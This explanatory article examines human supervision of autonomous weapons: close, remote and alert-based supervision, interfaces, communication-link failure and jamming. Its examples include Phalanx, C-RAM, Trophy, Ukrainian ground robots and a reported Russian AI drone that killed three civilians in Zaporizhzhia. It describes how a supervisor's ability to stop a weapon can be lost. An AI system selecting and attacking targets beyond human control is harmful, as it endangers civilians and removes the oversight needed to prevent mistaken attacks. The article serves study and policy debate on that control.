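# Human supervision of autonomous weapons: close visual supervision, remote supervision and supervision through alerts

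## What it means to supervise an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already own such weapons, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles, rockets and drones, and a person usually keeps watch while they run. This supervisor can, within limits, change the weapon's instructions or switch it off, but does not pick the targets. How much control the supervisor has in practice depends on where he or she is, whether he or she is watching, and how quickly the weapon fires. Governments and humanitarian organisations have argued for more than a decade about how much human involvement the use of these weapons requires.

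### Selecting and attacking

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains that selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, while attacking means any use of force against it. A weapon that performs both functions without a person is autonomous, however simple the rest of it is. A gun fixed to a ship's deck can therefore be autonomous, while an armed drone that flies itself along a route is not, as long as a pilot chooses the target and fires. The weapon doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. Existing autonomous weapons generally follow simple rules that compare sensor readings with a target profile, which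 is a general description of what to attack, such as an object with a certain speed and radar signature.

An autonomous weapon strikes objects that match a target profile, so the person who activates it does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The user of a remotely controlled weapon has decided all of this by launch. Supervision can give the user of an autonomous weapon some of this knowledge after activation, while there may still be time to act on it.

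A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In another 50, software recognises possible targets and a person decides whether to attack. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that people supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time. Its 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, says only that they "often" do. This change in wording is weak evidence that real-time supervision is becoming less common, but the paper also warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where, and against what, they use such weapons.

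The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious, asked a Group of Governmental Experts to work out elements of possible rules on autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted, by consensus, a characterisation that covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. "Identifying" was added late. An earlier draft had only selecting and engaging, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the word as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. Each added function narrows the class, since a weapon must be able to perform all of them unaided.

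By contrast, the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the word "capable" broadens the scope significantly. He is concerned with networks of sensors, but the word matters for supervision too. Read literally, it covers a weapon that could attack unaided, even while an operator watches it with a hand on the switch. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair explains that a system stays within the characterisation even if people choose the class of target in advance, provided the system determines for itself which objects in that class to attack. The case is different when personnel have already identified a particular formation.

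On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then apparently picked out the propane tanks. If so, the strike combined human control over the location with autonomous selection of the target. The account is based on recovered wreckage and information from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

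### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe an autonomous function as a closed loop in which sensors take in information, software processes it, the machine acts, and the cycle starts again. The usual terms describe a person's position relative to that loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has selected or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can override the weapon once it is running.

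These are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India notes, and the real degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can intervene before an engagement. They are also coarse, since "on the loop" describes both a soldier who has watched one gun continuously for ten minutes and a soldier who is responsible for forty drones and has looked at none of them.

Robotics has a more exact term, supervisory control, for when a robot carries out the whole task and a person gives it instructions from time to time, receives information back, and takes over when necessary. Under direct control, a person operates every function of the machine. Under shared control, the person and the machine split the work, as when a drone flies itself and a pilot handles the targeting. Civilian engineers often use supervisory control in space and deep under the sea, where signals take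 too long for closer control.

To judge when and how to step in, the supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to predict what it will do next, which requires a predictable environment. Most existing autonomous weapons are predictable enough because their users give them narrow tasks in constrained surroundings, such as the sea or the airspace around a base. Where the surroundings change quickly, the supervisor can no longer predict well and has to rely on noticing trouble as it develops.

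### Four powers

An officer might supervise a gun that defends a military base against rockets, mortar shells and drones. Its radar tracks whatever enters the airspace, its software compares each track with the target profiles, and in autonomous mode the gun fires on the matches. "Supervise" could mean any of four things here.

The supervisor may be able to monitor the gun, which means seeing the tracks, how the software has classified each one, whether the gun is about to fire, and what else is in the air, such as a helicopter bringing in wounded soldiers. Monitoring does not itself change what the gun does, but without it she has no good reason to use any other power.

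She may be able to change the gun's instructions and let it go on working. For example, she could remove drones from the list of targets, close the northern sector while friendly aircraft use it, or set autonomous mode to end at dawn. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the experts' group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), a draft that later versions have replaced, listed much the same controls: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Under that draft, states were also to ensure that a system could not "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2026), which wants a binding treaty, urged delegations in September 2026 to retain a stricter version, under which only a human can change the target and mission parameters. The first wording might let the gun's software widen a sector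 by a few degrees on its own, which the stricter version would forbid.

She may be able to intervene in a single engagement. If the gun locks on to the helicopter, she can cancel that attack while the gun continues to engage the rockets. This requires the system to display each engagement separately and give her a control for each. The ICRC observes that a person may be able to act on more than one loop, a low-level one for specific functions and a high-level one for general goals. Cancelling the attack on the helicopter is a low-level intervention, and closing the northern sector is a high-level one.

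Finally, she may be able to stop the system altogether. Civilian robots that do dangerous work generally have such a control, the "big red button". Because it stops the whole system, shutting down the gun to save the helicopter would let the rockets through. The ICRC cautions that an immediate interruption can be more dangerous than waiting, and stopping the system does not recall shells already in the air. The 2025 draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that no person could stop might still have satisfied the clause. Whether existing law requires more is disputed.

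An officer may have only some of these powers. She may be able to watch the weapon on a screen but have no way to stop it, or she may have a switch to stop it but have to guess when to use it because she cannot see what the weapon is doing.

### What the supervisor needs

The ICRC's 2019 report gives three conditions for effective on-the-loop supervision. The supervisor needs situational awareness, which means knowing what the weapon is doing, what surrounds it and what is likely to happen next. She needs enough time to override the weapon, deactivate it or take back control. She also needs a way to intervene, either through physical controls or, if the weapon operates at a distance, through a permanent communication link.

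If any one of these conditions fails, that is enough to lose the helicopter. The officer may know that it is friendly and have a working switch, and still learn of the engagement half a second too late. The conditions also depend on one another. Someone who lacks situational awareness has to build it before acting, which takes time. Three seconds might be ample for an officer who has followed the helicopter since it appeared on the radar, but too short for one who has just looked up from other work. This is why it matters that the ICRC asks for continuous situational awareness. A person who waits for an alert by definition lacks it, although the ICRC also suggests a guaranteed alert before every attack as one possible safeguard.

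In the ICRC's view, meeting all three conditions does not guarantee effective supervision. People trust machines too much (automation bias), lose track of a system's state, and may come to treat the machine as an authority that bears moral responsibility in their place. Air-defence systems already in service have shot down friendly aircraft before operators had time to deactivate the weapons.

### Meaningful human control

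Much of the political debate is about meaningful human control, the standard that people, not machines, must effectively determine the use of force. People disagree about what it requires. For the ICRC, it combines supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, predictability and reliability, and limits on tasks, targets, environments, time and space. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers whose work the ICRC draws on, stresses both control by design, which people exercise in development, and control in use, which they exercise at activation and during operation. Views can differ on how much weight each deserves. Someone who relies mainly on design, testing and tight limits can regard the base's gun as under control even if the officer rarely looks at it, while someone who relies mainly on control in use will ask what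 she could have done about the helicopter.

States have not agreed on what it means to supervise an autonomous weapon. Drafts from the Group of Governmental Experts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegations debated what the phrase means. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control". According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, even though the text is non-binding.

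The text that states finally adopted affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. States removed its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records. Weeks earlier, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called requirements of predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that its legal nature is still undecided.

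### Three modes of supervision

The officer could supervise her gun in three ways. Under close visual supervision, she is near the weapon, sees it and its surroundings directly, and has a control within reach. Under remote supervision, she is elsewhere, watches through sensors and acts through a communication link. Under supervision through alerts, she attends to something else until the system alerts her. The alert may be a request for her consent, a chance to veto or only a report of a fault.

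Dividing supervision into close visual supervision, remote supervision and supervision through alerts helps organize cases, but it is not a legal classification. The ICRC classifies control as direct, shared or supervisory according to how much the machine does, and all three kinds of supervision count as supervisory control. The experts' draft of December 2025 also set no separate rules for nearby and distant supervisors.

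Real systems mix the three modes, partly because the modes are defined by both where the supervisor is and whether she is watching, which can vary independently. An officer in a shelter thirty metres from the gun is close to it but may see the sky only on a radar screen. An alert can reach a person beside the weapon or on another continent. One crew may use all three modes in a night, watching from the gun at dusk, watching from a control room later, and only listening for an alarm by the early hours.

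A civilian scheme for uncrewed boats comes close to the three modes and avoids that mixture. In 2015 the *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* from the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT) proposed three levels of supervision, defined mainly by the operator's attention. In "attended" operation, watchstanders supervise the vessel continuously and stand ready to act. Distance does not matter as long as data arrive without interruption, so ACT counts remote piloting as attended by definition. In "monitored" operation, the operator works on other tasks, checks the vessel at regular intervals and relies partly on its alarms, but keeps a link to it and stays near enough to intervene. In "independent" operation, the operator checks the vessel's status periodically and otherwise depends largely on alarms.

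On ACT's scale, close visual supervision and uninterrupted remote supervision both count as attended, while supervision through alerts covers the two lower levels. Those two levels differ in whether the operator can still intervene when the alarm sounds. ACT accepts that in independent operation the link may be too poor for remote piloting and the vessel too far away for anyone to reach it in time. ACT lets each organisation choose a level based on the vessel, the waters and its own tolerance for risk. Independent operation can be reasonable for a boat surveying the seabed in light traffic, since a fault may mean losing no more than a day's data. If the base's gun operated this way, the officer would learn of an attack when she could no longer prevent it.

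## Close visual supervision

An officer supervising an autonomous gun at close range can see both the gun and the sky it defends. She can see where the barrel points, whether soldiers are crossing in front of it, and whether an approaching aircraft is a drone or a helicopter. But she needs a screen to see the aircraft's track, how the software has classified it, and the order in which the gun will engage its targets, because these exist only as data. Seeing the barrel swing towards a helicopter could warn her of a mistake, but only very late.

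A supervisor on the spot has better reasons to change the gun's instructions, but changing them is no easier, because she still has to enter them at a console. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) divides human control into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment and interaction between person and machine. Limits on the environment include using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it runs. The supervisor can check whether such a condition still holds. If a bus of civilian workers pulls up at the northern gate, she can close the northern sector or send the bus away.

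Cancelling a single attack is difficult when several aircraft are close together. If four drones and a helicopter are in the same part of the sky, the supervisor has to match the helicopter she sees to its track on the screen before she can cancel the attack on it. Stopping the gun altogether requires no matching, so it suits a nearby supervisor best, but it also lets the drones through.

### Evidence from outside the weapon

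The main advantage of direct sight is that the supervisor's evidence doesn't come from the weapon's own sensors. This matters with the Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), the gun's software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the point the gun defends, and whether its speed falls between preset limits, which the crew can adjust by hand.

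None of these checks identifies the object. A friendly aircraft that flew straight at the ship at a speed within the limits would pass all three. Some air-defence systems also send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile or may just have a broken transponder. Such equipment is uncommon on close-in guns, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. A sailor who looks up may recognise the aircraft by its shape, which the gun's radar does not record.

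Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose the software wrongly treats one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a target, and a person looking at the aircraft misjudges one in 20. If the causes of the two errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one friendly aircraft in roughly 20,000. But if the person looks only at the gun's radar picture, she sees the same misleading information as the software. She will then tend to misjudge the same aircraft, and the combined rate could stay close to one in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that she has time to look at every aircraft and act on what she sees, which is often untrue.

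People and machines may make mistakes for different reasons. The ICRC observes that image-recognition software does not understand meaning or context, and so makes mistakes that a person never would. Rule-based systems also err. At a 2016 meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), an expert on missile defence acknowledged that Israel's Iron Dome had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for potential threats. A supervisor who sees the aircraft can recognise such a mistake, but one who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" has nothing in view that contradicts the label.

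### A control that needs no radio

A second advantage of close supervision is that a switch wired to the gun still works when the enemy jams the radio. Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, is mounted on armoured vehicles and shoots down incoming rockets and missiles. If the vehicle has a crew, they can override the system or shut it down by hand, without a communications link. Supervising it on an uncrewed vehicle would require one. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that, according to published details, Trophy shuts down if that link fails, which would leave the vehicle without its protection. The speaker who presented Trophy at the ICRC meeting said instead that nobody should use it where communications are unreliable, and that an operator who let it run after losing contact would be accountable for that decision. A system left running like this may go on firing with nobody able to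 stop it.

### Crews on ships, bases and vehicles

Some of the oldest autonomous weapons in service operate with people nearby, but those people do much of their supervising from a console. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop, because the guns are the last line of defence. On a warship, the operator who can abort an attack usually sits inside the hull, while the people who can see the sky are on the bridge or on lookout. A lookout's warning is therefore useful only if it reaches the operator.

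The United States brought the Phalanx ashore as part of C-RAM, a system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, after its forces in Iraq asked for such protection in 2004. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the system at the ICRC meeting. The commander decides when to activate it, oversees it while it runs and can deactivate it at any time. Its computer uses constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to work out the zones in which the system may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves in flight. The version at sea can also fire on fast attack boats, but the one on land engages only threats in the air. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

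An officer standing outdoors at such a base can see the weather, an approaching helicopter and anyone near the gun, but she will rarely see a mortar round in flight. The round's track, its predicted point of impact and the boundaries of the firing zones appear only on the console. She therefore depends on the radar to follow the target, and watching the scene directly is most useful for noticing what else the gun might hit.

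Participants at the 2016 meeting asked whether C-RAM's speed left time for a person to intervene. They were told that the system operates only for limited periods. That gives fewer chances for something to go wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop a particular burst of fire. Participants also heard that there had been no reports of collateral damage in eleven years. This is a good record, but the information comes from the armed forces that own the weapon, and the firing zones, self-destructing rounds and short periods of use could explain it as well as supervision could.

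Active protection systems leave their crews even less to do during an attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models, seven of them in use in 2017, all designed to detect, select and engage projectiles without human help. Trophy's radar tracks an incoming munition, and if the computer calculates that the munition will hit the vehicle, the system fires small metal balls at the munition. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within ten metres. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that a person has far too little time to authorise or supervise the engagement.

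They also write that the crew can override the system or shut it down. Both statements can be true because the crew exercises control by deciding whether the system is on. A crew normally leaves Trophy on for a whole journey. This choice depends partly on what they see around the vehicle, since many active protection systems use explosive rounds that can injure soldiers or civilians walking alongside. Worry about such injuries was one reason the United States had not fielded an active protection system by 2017. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without civilian casualties. The first operational system, the Soviet Drozd, protected only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew could crudely control which area it covered by turning the turret.

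Similar automation is now reaching smaller guns. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the system detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. A marine who still has to fire the gun is a gunner aided by Bullfrog, and becomes a supervisor only if the gun fires by itself.

Soldiers could supervise armed ground robots closely by walking beside them, but Ukraine has used the robots to keep soldiers out of frontline positions. In late 2025, its robots held such positions for 45 days in place of infantry. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that operators controlled them remotely from safe locations.

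### Limits of direct sight

Ukraine's defence minister wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield because of the danger to people near the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Those operators flew their drones remotely, but from close enough for Russian units to find them. A supervisor who has to keep a weapon in view is exposed in the same way. The weapon itself may also endanger her. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone that had been out of control for only three minutes capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

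The curvature of the Earth also limits how far a supervisor can see. The distance to the horizon, in kilometres, is about 3.57 times the square root of the observer's eye height in metres. An officer whose eyes are two metres above flat ground has a horizon about 5 kilometres away, and a sailor whose eyes are fifteen metres above the water has one about 14 kilometres away. A missile flying five metres above the waves could in principle come into the sailor's view at around 22 kilometres, but it would be too small to see at that distance. The Russian S-400 air-defence system can reportedly engage aircraft up to 250 kilometres away, which is too far for anyone beside its launcher to identify a target by eye.

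Night, fog and smoke shorten the range further, and they affect human sight more than radar or infrared cameras. One South Korean sentry gun can reportedly detect a person 2.2 kilometres away in the dark. The supervisor therefore loses independent evidence in conditions where the weapon may still work.

Close visual supervision also becomes harder as the number of targets and weapons grows. The S-400 can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once, but a person can look closely at only one. An officer with guns on opposite sides of a base can stand beside only one of them, and even with a single gun, her attention will fade over a long watch. Supervising many weapons this way takes many people, yet armed forces want autonomous weapons partly to save personnel.

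Some attacks are also too fast for close visual supervision. Britain's Rapier air-defence system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, and an active protection system takes a fraction of a second.

### People on the scene also make mistakes

All this assumes that people who can see a target usually recognise it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a case in which they did not. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded,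 one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

The snipers and machine-gunners were trained soldiers with good optics, and their reports agreed, but the reports may have been less independent than they seemed. The soldiers were on the same mountainside after the same exhausting night, and if they knew of the intercepts, they were expecting to see an approaching enemy. Direct sight doesn't depend on a weapon's sensors, but observers can still mislead one another or all be misled by the same expectation.

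Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants machines to inform lethal decisions, not make them. He argues that close ground combat depends on judging intent and context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and in his view no amount of data or computing power will let a machine tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, so his argument hardly applies to a Phalanx at sea. One man's experience also can't establish how often people err compared with machines. And his soldiers were choosing a target themselves, whereas a supervisor checks a choice a machine has already made, and she may catch some of its errors even if she is wrong fairly often.

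A human supervisor can also introduce errors. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. As Boulanin and Verbruggen recount, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them. They were judging what the system showed them, so the case doesn't test supervision by direct sight, but it shows that people close to danger can override accurate information. A machine has no life to protect, and one speaker at the ICRC meeting suggested that it could wait longer than a soldier for signs that a person is a legitimate target.

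CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studied recent US operations, recommended that governments focus on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on human control as a process. By that standard, a nearby supervisor is worth having if she prevents more mistakes than she causes. She is most likely to do that in clear daylight, with a single weapon and a slow target, and least likely at night against a missile.

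## Remote supervision

An army could move the officer who supervises the base's gun to a control room 40 kilometres away, out of range of the mortars. Cameras would replace her view of the sky, and a radio link would replace the switch wired to the gun. She would still have all four powers, to monitor the gun, change its instructions, cancel an attack and stop the gun, but how well she could use them would depend on the radio link.

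### From the camera to the gun and back

Suppose a helicopter carrying wounded soldiers approaches while the gun is tracking drones. The officer can save the helicopter only if a camera captures it, the link carries the picture and a screen displays it. She then has to recognise the helicopter and decide what to do, her command has to reach the gun, and the gun has to carry it out.

The camera limits what the remote officer can know. When zoomed in far enough to identify an aircraft, it might have a field of view of five degrees, which covers about 175 metres at a distance of two kilometres. It would have to point in 72 directions to look all the way round. An officer standing on the base may notice a bus of civilian workers at the northern gate out of the corner of her eye. The remote officer, with her camera on the southern sky, doesn't see the bus and so has no reason to close the northern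 sector. A narrow field of view therefore mostly weakens her power to change the gun's instructions, because although the controls still work, she doesn't learn that she should use them.

Next, the link has to carry the picture, but uncompressed high-definition video needs about 1.5 gigabits per second, far more than a battlefield radio usually offers. Software compresses the video by discarding fine detail and sending mainly the changes from one frame to the next. Fitting it into five megabits per second leaves about one bit in 300. Film viewers rarely notice the loss, but a distant helicopter may cover only a few dozen pixels, and the lost detail may include the marking that identifies it. Compression therefore weakens monitoring even when the link works well. If the link gets worse, the picture may freeze, and a frozen picture of an empty sky looks the same as a live one.

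Delay matters most when the remote officer tries to cancel a single attack. Suppose the picture reaches her 0.6 seconds late, she needs 2 seconds to recognise the helicopter and press a button, and her command takes 0.4 seconds to reach the gun. The command arrives 3 seconds after the camera captured the scene, and a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second has moved 180 metres in that time. If the gun fires after 2.5 seconds, her command is too late, but an officer beside the gun with a wired switch could have saved the helicopter. The delay makes no practical difference when she closes a sector until dawn.

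Distance causes little of this delay over a direct radio link, since a signal covers 40 kilometres in about 0.13 milliseconds. Compression, encryption and relays usually take much longer. Sending the signal through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds roughly a quarter of a second in each direction, however good the equipment is.

An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on its frequencies. The noise interferes with reception at the receiver, and in open space the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. The gun therefore receives a jammer 4 kilometres away 100 times as strongly as an equally powerful transmitter in the control room 40 kilometres away. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies reduce this advantage but don't remove it. The gun's video may still get through, because its receiver is beside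 the officer and far from the jammer. She could then watch the gun attack the helicopter while she presses a stop button that has no effect. Heavy jamming can take away all four powers, but losing the power to stop is the most serious because she has no backup for it.

### What the screen has to show

A remote supervisor receives information from the weapon and gives it commands only through its interface, which consists of screens, menus and buttons. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes three properties that the interface has to support. Observability means that the supervisor can follow the weapon's status, predictability means that she can understand how it behaves, and directability means that she can influence it. If she had observability and directability but not predictability,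 she would know what the weapon was doing and could stop it, but would not know when she needed to.

Puscas also uses a standard division of situational awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. For the officer, perceiving means seeing a track to the north and its speed. Comprehending means realising that the track is the medical flight and that it has entered a sector where the gun may fire. Projecting means knowing that the gun will fire on it in eight seconds unless something changes. A screen that only plots tracks gives her the first level, and she has to work out the other two herself in the little time she has.

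The more a system does by itself, the more its interface has to show the operator about the automation. Puscas reports proposals that the interface should display the current mode and the automation's limits, help the operator switch modes (including to manual control), and make the system's actions understandable and predictable. The officer would need to see whether the gun is in autonomous mode, and whether heavy rain has degraded its radar more than its designers allowed for. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, which Puscas quotes, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with "traceable feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

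The system status shown to a remote supervisor should include the state of the communication link. She needs to know how old the picture is, whether the link is getting worse, and whether the gun has received and carried out her command. A button that lights up when she presses it doesn't confirm that the gun received the command. If she orders the gun to stop and no confirmation comes back, she can't tell whether it has stopped or is still firing.

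She also needs to be able to look where she wants. In studies of reconnaissance drones that Puscas cites, operators preferred to "fly the camera", putting it where the mission required without controlling the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, so designers automated the flying. Similar automation could help the officer with the narrow field of view, if she can click on a track and have the nearest camera turn to it.

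A simpler display isn't always better. Many of the specialists Puscas draws on think that a clean screen merely hides a system's complexity from its users. But too much information can also mislead. Puscas blames the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 partly on a poorly designed and overly complex display on the USS Vincennes, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen emphasise the officers' stress. These explanations are compatible, since a bad display does most harm to people under stress. The officers on the Vincennes could have gone to look at the sky, though the airliner may have been too far away for this to help. The officer in the control room doesn't have that option. No interface can replace learning beforehand how the weapon is likely to behave.

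### When the link fails

Designers and commanders have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if it loses contact with its supervisor. It can abort its attack, loiter until contact returns, go back to a safe place or continue the attack.

If the gun ceases fire, nobody comes under attack from a weapon that no person can stop. But an enemy with a jammer can then switch off the base's defences before launching rockets. A drone or ground robot that returns to its own side also avoids unsupervised attacks, but it has to find its way without the link and perhaps without satellite navigation, which the enemy can also jam, and it may lead the enemy to its operators. A drone that loiters can still attack later under supervision, but it needs another rule for whether to land, crash or attack when its battery runs out.

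If the gun continues, the base keeps its protection but the helicopter loses its last safeguard. The enemy has then made a supervised weapon unsupervised by jamming its communications link. Whether human control survives jamming therefore depends on a rule someone chose beforehand. Once the link is jammed, even an attentive supervisor with a well-designed screen can do nothing about it.

Engineers can design a remotely supervised gun to keep firing until it receives a stop command, but a jammer can block that command. They can instead send the gun a permission signal, say every half-second, and have it cease fire after two seconds without one. The gun then stops if a jammer blocks the signal or the officer lets it lapse. A longer wait prevents brief interruptions from disarming the gun, but it may also let the gun complete several attacks after losing contact.

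When a weapon continues an attack after losing its link, it also matters who chose the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, until recently, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine's defence ministry described an interceptor of this kind in June 2026. According to Outlook India, an operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, which the interceptor can then complete. If such a weapon loses its link, it finishes an attack that a person decided on, but nobody can call it off if a civilian aircraft comes too close. A weapon that loses its link while still searching will choose its target with nobody watching. This is why Outlook India cautions that resistance to jamming doesn't by itself make a drone autonomous.

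### Remote weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers examples of successful remote control, as well as reasons why armies want to do without it. In the best-known success, a Droid TW 12.7, a ground vehicle with a machine gun, held a position for 45 days. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that this one robot defended an intersection while its operator sat some 10 kilometres away. Drones overhead watched the area continuously and transmitted what they detected, and the operator fired once a threat was confirmed. The overhead view made up for the robot's own narrow view.

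Washington Technology dates the operation to the summer of 2025, while The Cipher Brief places it late in that year. ArmyInform, the military's news outlet, publicised it on 24 December in *Our terminator* (2025), so the later date may be that of the publicity, not the fighting. The claim that the Droid stopped every attack without any Ukrainian losses comes from the Ukrainian military itself. Because a person fired the gun, the Droid wasn't an autonomous weapon. Its record suggests that a remote link can keep working for weeks at the front, but is little evidence of how well someone could supervise a gun that chose its own targets.

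A remote supervisor can also respond to things that a target profile leaves out, such as surrender. In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted ground vehicle near Lyman, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. An autonomous gun whose target profile was "person in this area" would still have treated them as targets.

But remote control protects operators only if the enemy can't reach them. Since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front line. Besides the brigade that lost most of its drone operators in a week, The Cipher Brief describes another that lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. In the near term, Ukraine wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country. That would keep them safer, but a longer link generally needs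 more relays, and each relay adds delay and gives the enemy another target. Ukraine's ultimate goal is full autonomy, which would remove both the operator and the link.

Ukrainians disagree about how much autonomy to give weapons. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst quoted by Washington Technology, says Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide whom to kill, because children and elderly people still live near the fighting. Ukrainian officials told the same outlet that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that these tests targeted fuel storage and military equipment. Both positions could be sincere, because attacking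 a fuel depot deep in enemy-held territory is very different from firing on people near a village.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia may already have killed civilians with a drone that had neither an operator nor a communications link. On 6 July 2026, a drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Nobody seriously disputes the deaths. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone had failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of its presumed target.

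The evidence about the hardware is also fairly strong. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two similar drones that hadn't exploded. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed this from photographs. Reports of such drones also predate the strike. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone built from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* reported his statement about the attack and his later statement that Russia was using an autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”,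 utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, he says that the drone carried only a camera and a computer.

The rest of the account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, who told the New York Times that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They also said they had read the software on an unencrypted module and found terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

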